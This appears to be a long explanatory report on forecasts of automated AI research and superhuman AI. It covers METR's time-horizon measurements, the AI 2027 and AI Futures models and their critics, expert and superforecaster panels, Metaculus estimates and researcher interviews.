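Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has grown faster among newer models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks, estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for those released since 2024. The previous version's estimates were 165 and 109 days, so revising the task set and including fewer models shortened them by about a fifth.

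| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

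Some of the acceleration may come from how METR fits its curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour. But the pace held up afterwards, with the horizon doubling about every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November.

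The human timings are another weak point, because METR treats each task's length as exact even when only a few people attempted it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of three and a half months, that would move a forecast date by about four months.

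The fast pace could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the pace to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it used only a small share of their compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share, it can grow only about as fast as total compute, and the essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A reader added that the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its older, slower slope after o3. By November 2026 the 50% horizon showed no such slowdown.

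### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time only if its test set contains enough tasks that the model fails. As models improve, fewer such tasks remain, and the upper end of the confidence interval becomes much less informative. When METR (2026) first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Adding tasks narrowed the interval, but Time Horizon 1.1 still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

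Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what this set can measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports. In May METR added a notice to its charts that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the change. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

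Models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of the research that people still do at AI companies, so the time horizon measured on checkable tasks could keep doubling for some time before anyone can automate the whole job.

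### Turning a horizon into a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to choose a required horizon and a doubling time. From the 16-hour horizon of March 2026, a working month (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, and ten working years (20,000 hours) is 10.3 doublings away.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
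| Ten working years | Early 2029 | Early 2032 |

The two choices move the date by five years, more than the uncertainty in the measurement does. Starting from 8.5 hours, the low end of METR's interval, makes the dates at most about six months later, and starting from 55 hours, the high end, makes them at most about a year earlier. If AI can do tasks that take a 40-hour week in November 2026, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach tasks that take a working month in mid-2027 and ten working years in mid-2029.

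Nobody has measured the required horizon. An AI system might need a very long horizon on METR's tasks before it can reliably do much shorter real-world tasks, which are messier and need more background. The required horizon could also be shorter than the charts suggest if companies build good tools that split large projects into parts the system can check.

### The AI 2027 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario. Its milestone is the superhuman coder, which a company has when 5% of its compute can run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer it employs, and each agent completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding here includes carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run, so this milestone would come before full automation.

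Their simpler method extends METR's trend in five steps:

1. Start from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
3. Choose a doubling time, with a central estimate of 4.5 months, and decide whether it will stay constant.
4. Add about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and allow for companies having better models in-house than the public ones METR tests.
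5. Shorten the total to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

They gave most inputs a range, drew values from it at random and repeated the calculation many times. Lifland's range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. He thought a superhuman coder would need to handle about six months of real work, and that this corresponded to ten years on METR's easier tasks.

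The third step has a large effect on the forecast. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those take 73 months and end in spring 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same 16.3 doublings would take 37 months and end in spring 2028. Lifland gave this pattern a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%, because recent doublings had been faster and because, at least for people, moving from one-month to two-month projects seems to require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day projects.

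Separately, the speed-up in the fifth step multiplies the pace of software progress by a factor that rises as AI approaches the milestone. In the authors' example, the factor is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there it should have been 1.87, but an error in the code made it 3.06. The authors disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about nine months earlier.

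The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. The forecasters estimate when AI will score 1.5, about what they think the best human would get, and then add time for the differences between the test and the actual job. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, and about 7 for speed and cost. With the smaller gaps included, his central estimates add up to a little over 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch add up to about 75 months.

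| Forecast of the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | None |
| Time-horizon method, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | None | None |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | None | None |
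| Overall judgment, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Dates outside brackets are medians, and the ranges have an 80% probability of containing the true date. The year 2027 was among the most likely single years in every model-based forecast, but no overall median was that early. Both of Lifland's model medians then changed by two years in response to a month of feedback.

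### Objections to the model

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who worked through the code in 2025. He concentrated on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. So the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value.

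If doublings get shorter over time, the required horizon hardly affects the forecast, even though it is supposedly one of the model's main inputs. Raising it from ten years to 1,200 years then adds only about four months, compared with 31 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months. Another reader reran the whole simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

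The physicist also showed that the historical data cannot settle the shape of the curve. Two accelerating curves he fitted to METR's measurements matched about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. In METR's own comparison, which used AI models released up to March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in finite time. But those AI models had short horizons, and the authors expected much of the acceleration to come at longer ones.

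When he ran the speed-up calculation backwards, it implied that research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times its normal pace. This makes no sense, because a factor of 1 already means no help from AI. The error the authors later disclosed explains the result. With the formula they had intended, the factor approaches 1 further back in time but never falls below it.

He also found that the simulation did not use the fitted RE-Bench curve, but ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those ranges. He agreed that a graph other members of the group had shared as AI 2027's prediction did not represent the model. He also accepted several other points and made changes, including treating the 10% figure as uncertain, but still disagreed about method.

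The revisions to AI 2027 kept the idea that each doubling of the time horizon could take less time than the one before. In AI Futures Project discussions, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, defended this idea with an example. A person's performance on a task rises by one point for every hour of work. An AI system starts ten points ahead because of its knowledge, but gains only 0.9 points an hour. The person catches up after 100 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI's rate improves to 0.95, the horizon is 200 hours, and at 0.99 it is 1,000. At 1.0 the person never catches up. Steady improvement in one ability would therefore produce shorter and shorter doublings, and eventually an infinite horizon.

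One reader objected that AI systems usually gain less and less from extra time and then stop gaining, and that people work for only about 40 years. Chess programs became superhuman without solving infinitely long puzzles. By the same reasoning, an AI with a horizon of ten years or less could surpass every software engineer, so superhuman ability does not require the trend to reach infinity. Another reader pointed out that better computers helped engineers design better chips for decades, yet chip progress stayed exponential.

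These objections weaken the case for one particular curve. The doublings could still plausibly get shorter, especially if long projects consist mostly of shorter tasks that AI can already do. But a forecaster has little evidence for choosing 10% over 5% or zero, and that choice can move the date by years.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is an easier test than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require 30 times the speed. It also compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could reach the milestone while its engineers were still useful.

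The new model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would need. It then simulates how AI research speeds up as more of it is automated. The authors said it put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model, in significant part because they now expected less help from AI before that point. METR's trend had not slowed, so the new dates came mainly from a different calculation. Kokotajlo said his own median had moved less, from about 2027 to 2029.

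The dates soon started to move back:

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's new task set showed a faster trend, and newly tested models continued it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace.

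By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were dissatisfied with time horizons. They wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

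Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 was required. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. The required uplift is easier to make sense of than a required time horizon, but the current uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as a rough lower bound, based on a METR study whose results METR itself thought were too low. Starting from 1.04 would delay the date to spring 2030.

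The forecasters then used three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue. These gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and used the same model of how research speeds up. Their individual forecasts also stayed very wide. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

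### Kwa's simpler model

The METR researcher Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original time-horizon paper, published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in February 2026. The simplified model forecasts when AI research will be almost fully automated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Under Kwa's assumptions, if AI does a share f of the work and people's time is the only limit, research becomes 1/(1−f) times as fast. An uplift of 1.6 then corresponds to 37.5% automation, and an uplift of 100 to 99% automation. The real gain would be smaller wherever limited compute slowed researchers down.

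In the AI Futures Model, coding can become fully automated, after which AI labour can grow far faster than the compute available for experiments. Its results are therefore sensitive to how well one can replace the other. In the runs of Kwa's model that reach 99% automation around 2034, labour and compute stay roughly in balance, so a simple formula for combining them is a reasonable approximation.

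Kwa's approach can also be checked against past data. If doublings do not get easier, the date for automation can be as late as 2049. But if AI gave researchers hardly any uplift before 2025 and a lot in 2026, automation must be rising too steeply for such a late date. This check is only as reliable as the uplift figures, which come largely from surveys and guesses.

### The November 2026 revision

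The latest revision followed METR's estimate in November that progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached about five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

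They now forecast a further milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect this during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their simpler extrapolations gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The mid-2028 date came from extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027.

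The earliest date, February 2027, came from the AI Futures Model itself, using only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the date later, because growth between May and November was then slower than in most of the histories first kept. This filtering is a reasonable way to use new data if the model is right and only its inputs were wrong. But a result that was very unlikely under the model could also mean that the model itself is wrong. The authors looked into why the model had failed and reached no firm conclusion.

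In the typical run that passed the filter, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median researcher. METR's November tests give some reason to doubt that, because models could not design a single evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and models may be better at choosing experiments that a computer can score. But if their research taste is still below a median researcher's, February 2027 is probably too early.

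Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that much of Anthropic's acceleration probably came from more compute for experiments. He also objected to the step from automated research to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, because data from outside AI research could still be scarce. METR's findings at Anthropic cover only AI research, so they neither support nor weaken that objection.

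## Panels of experts and superforecasters

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who share a model. A panel collects answers from many people who can reason differently, so one bad assumption affects the result less. But panelists mostly have the same evidence as everyone else, and a panel's results depend heavily on whom the organisers invite and how they word the questions. Most panels have asked about AI's general abilities rather than recursive self-improvement. The main exception is a small pilot survey from 2025.

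### A pilot survey on accelerated progress

METR ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute and published the results in August 2025. Eight AI experts and ten superforecasters took part. The organisers invited the experts for their technical research or AI forecasting experience. One had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR warns that these experts do not represent AI experts in general. The superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, or had been highly accurate on a public forecasting site.

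The main question was how likely effective compute is to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The growth in effective compute between two models is how many times the older model's compute developers would have needed to match the newer model using algorithms from the older model's time, given about three months to adapt to the extra compute. If the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute rose fourfold. No single benchmark can compare very different models, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who judge the models' economic value.

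Six years of progress in two years is a threefold acceleration, but it requires the annual growth factor to rise by much more than three times. If effective compute grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, it grew a millionfold over the six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. The acceleration would count even if AI did not cause it, for example if it came from a surge in chip purchases. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

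| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| The same, if a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

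The percentages are medians. METR concluded that AI's results on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. If AI beat human researchers on such projects, the two groups' medians for a threefold acceleration by the deadline would almost match, at about one in five, so both groups would still think it unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in this scenario, but this is true only of the superforecasters, as the experts' estimates hardly changed.

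An expert who says 20% with or without the condition either is already almost certain that AI systems will beat people at month-long projects or thinks their doing so would make little difference to the pace of progress. The experts gave a much higher probability if AI could replace human researchers, so they evidently saw a large gap between doing well on projects and doing the whole job. The panelists expected even less from RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day. Many thought AI would reach the maximum score by 2027 anyway, so they would learn little from a high score.

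The deadline also makes the question stricter than it looks. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by January 2027. If progress kept to its old pace throughout 2027, five years' worth would have to come in 2028. A panelist who expected an intelligence explosion to start in late 2028 could therefore reasonably have given a low probability. Lifland and colleagues report that METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was about twice the historical pace, and that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Even if the whole field moved at twice the old pace through 2027, it would still need four years' worth of progress in 2028.

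Cunningham and colleagues list the pilot's range of 8–20% alongside Clark's 60% as evidence for acceleration. Clark's forecast came nine months later, but the higher number does not show that opinion had shifted, because Clark was forecasting full automation. That might arrive by the end of 2028 without yet having tripled the pace of progress.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about how acceleration would affect the world. METR asked them about extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was at least 36 times the superforecasters'. Both groups raised their estimates when asked to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained because they raised them by similar proportions.

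According to their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration of AI research to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether such an acceleration implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. The two groups could therefore agree on how fast AI research will speed up and still disagree widely about the effects outside the field.

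### What a median leaves out

With so few participants, the medians are fragile. Here are two invented panels of eight experts, each giving the probability of a threefold acceleration:

| | Individual answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that agrees | 15%, 16%, 18%, 19%, 21%, 22%, 24%, 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Split panel | 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 35%, 80%, 90%, 90% | 20% | 38% |

The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and the fifth. The split panel's median is 20%, but none of its members gave an answer close to that. Four think acceleration very unlikely, three think it very likely, and one puts it at 35%. If that one member changed her answer to 75%, the median would double to 40%. If the fifth member of the panel that agrees made the same change, the median would rise only from 20% to 20.5%.

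A government reading a panel's forecast of "20%" would want to know whether the members agree. If they do, 20% is a fair description of what they think. If they are split into two camps, finding out what the camps disagree about would be more useful than the average, because one of them is probably badly wrong.

Medians are still worth reporting because they keep one careless or extreme answer from deciding the result. METR says participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. If four people say 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean is about 2.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% answer. A median works best when the reader can also see the individual answers, or at least the quartiles.

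The superforecasters' medians were 8% overall and 18% on the condition that AI beats people at month-long projects. A single forecaster who gave both numbers could think that condition at most about 44% likely, since 18% of 44% is already about 8%. The same calculation gives at best a rough idea of what the group expected, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other.

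### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it surveys computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it plans to continue for three years. Participants give probabilities and explain them in writing. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether they change their minds and, eventually, which of them were right.

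*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. A range that reflects only the typical expert's uncertainty is therefore too narrow by a factor of roughly 1.4. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predicted.

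LEAP's best-known dates, the medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, come from a survey in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% in both groups. It then asked when this would happen if it did. So 2050 is the median date on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, and the overall chance by then is lower. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an approximate version of the forecast without that assumption:

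| By the year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, so their forecast is several years later than its headline date suggests. The probability is already about one in five by 2039.

The institute's article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares panelists' forecasts of AI's impact, not its timing, with those from summer 2025. Both surveys asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely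 changed. Of the individual respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more. These changes are small for a nine-month period in which the AI Futures Project moved its dates later by years and then began to move them earlier.

The same survey asked about METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of eight hours by 2030. These answers are hard to reconcile. The first implies a doubling about every seven months, while the second allows at least three years for about 1.2 more doublings. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown from 2027 or they did not check one answer against the other. The superforecasters were more consistent, with a median of 2028 for eight hours. Before the survey closed,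 METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

LEAP came closest to asking about recursive self-improvement in late 2025, when it ran a survey on AI research and development. The published highlights, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, give no date for automating AI research, but they cover things one would expect to change if it happened. The median expert thought that leading AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million, or growth of about 7% a year. Experts who thought AI was about to replace most research staff would probably have given a much higher figure, unless they expected companies to keep the staff anyway.

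The experts also forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the whole jump came from five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The error is therefore smaller than it sounds, but five years is still a large error. Individual forecasts also varied widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030. Todd (2026) concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters have generally underestimated recent progress more than AI experts have.

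*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked experts about risk in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, and at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then. These answers assume a pace of progress, so they don't help predict it. Another result does bear on timing, which is that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A restriction on releases might or might not amount to one, since a company could keep using an unreleased model for research.

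### How the wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence that a question's wording affects forecasts comes from an autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers who had recently published in the field's leading venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because occupations are made up of tasks. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the researchers may have pictured a few jobs that people would keep anyway, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

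The inconsistency extends to AI research itself. The researchers gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to do every task by the early 2030s, but their median estimate of the chance that it could do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and only 10% by 2043. A reader could cite either the 25% or the 5% as the field's view of automated AI research in 2023.

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They asked some researchers for the year in which an event would become, say, 50% likely, and others for its probability by a particular year. The second group's answers generally implied later dates. For example, someone asked for a year might say that AI will have a 50% chance of doing all human tasks by 2045, but the same person might say 30% if asked for the probability by 2045. Both answers sound sensible, and few people would notice that they conflict.

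This means that in any poll on the subject, many respondents have no settled forecast for the organisers to uncover. They work out an answer when they see the question, and its form influences that answer, so polls with different wording will differ partly because of the wording. METR's pilot asked for a probability by a fixed date, the form that tends to produce slower forecasts, while LEAP's AGI question asked respondents to give years. Even if both had asked about the same event, their results would not be directly comparable. Changes over time are safer to interpret when the organisers repeat the same question to the same people, as LEAP did with its impact scale.

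The 2023 survey also asked respondents to judge an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could cause an intelligence explosion, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. By 80,000 Hours' summary, they thought the chance of an explosion at that stage was about 50%. This is compatible with the pilot's 20% for a smaller, threefold acceleration, because that acceleration had to happen before 2029, whereas the survey's respondents could assume AI had already automated research and development, whenever that might be.

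One of LEAP's first surveys also had a wording problem. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported those percentages as the probabilities of the three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the two are different. A panelist who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 20% of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 20% for rapid progress even though she thinks it has no chance of happening. After the criticism, the institute revised its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

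The same critic objected that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive, so people who expected very little progress had no suitable option. That would push answers upwards even if the institute reported them carefully. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because it has a yes-or-no outcome, which depends on whether more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. However, it measures when experts will accept that AGI has arrived, which could be some time after it does.

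### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, updates its estimates continuously. Its closest long-running question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with about 1,900 forecasters. A single system has to meet four conditions:

1. It reliably passes a two-hour conversation test, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.
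2. It can follow written instructions to assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware.
3. It scores at least 75% on every subject in a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and 90% on average.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

None of these requirements involves research. 80,000 Hours notes that a system could meet the definition without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. A system could also do excellent AI research, which requires no physical manipulation, but fail the definition because of the model car. Automated AI research could therefore come before or after general AI as defined here.

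The estimate has moved a long way in both directions:

| Date of estimate | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The first and last medians are seven months apart, though the median moved by more than three years in between. The AI Futures Project's dates followed a similar path, so both groups may have been reacting to the same news or to each other. Either way, their recent agreement does not amount to two independent pieces of evidence.

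Another Metaculus question, on the number of months between a weaker form of general AI and the first superintelligence, relates more closely to the speed of self-improvement. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 28.1 months, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 8.45 to 117 months. The weaker form has a definition that is easier to meet and a median date of September 2027. Adding 28 months gives superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. This implausible order comes from combining medians from different groups of forecasters, since only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence.

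A panel's forecast can depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. In a 2022 survey that used the four-part Metaculus definition, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of general AI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the gap. But Samotsvety's members had also chosen to study AI, and people who expect little from a technology seldom spend years on it. Metaculus seems to attract similar people. The 2022 superforecasters, by contrast, knew less about AI, and some of their forecasts about training compute had already proved wrong.

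Outside experts and superforecasters also lack the best evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies internal productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of how research gets done as the most informative data on AI's role in AI research. AI companies keep nearly all of this data private, so most panelists must rely on what the companies' staff choose to report.

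## Interviews with AI researchers in companies and universities

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked what automated AI research would look like, whether it would feed back on itself, and what milestones would signal a rapid acceleration. Their list of questions did not include one about dates, so the study has no median forecast to compare with a panel's, but the reasons the researchers gave are useful for judging timing.

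### Who took part

Field and colleagues invited 182 people. Of the 25 who agreed, seven had written papers on AI-assisted research or on intelligence explosions, and eight came from workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through referrals or through contacts from MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

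The sample was not random, and it probably over-represents people who take recursive self-improvement seriously. Someone who thinks the idea is silly is less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it. The organisers looked for dissent by contacting critics and asking participants to recommend people they disagreed with. But 157 of the people they invited did not take part, and their views are unknown.

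The company and university participants also differed in seniority. All the company participants were research scientists, while five of the nine academics were PhD students. With groups this small, seniority could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

The team's method of classifying answers is another weakness. Severin Field, the first author, identified the themes alone. For the charts that compare groups, Claude assigned each participant a position based on their transcript. Nobody measured how often a second reader would have classified an answer differently. The example prompt in the appendix also included the type of organisation the participant worked for. This could have biased Claude towards classifying academics' ambiguous answers as sceptical, which would exaggerate the split between the groups.

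### Where the participants agreed and disagreed

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, in which AI tools speed up researchers' work, then take over parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally run whole cycles of research. Participants disagreed about whether today's methods lead to that last stage and about what would happen afterwards.

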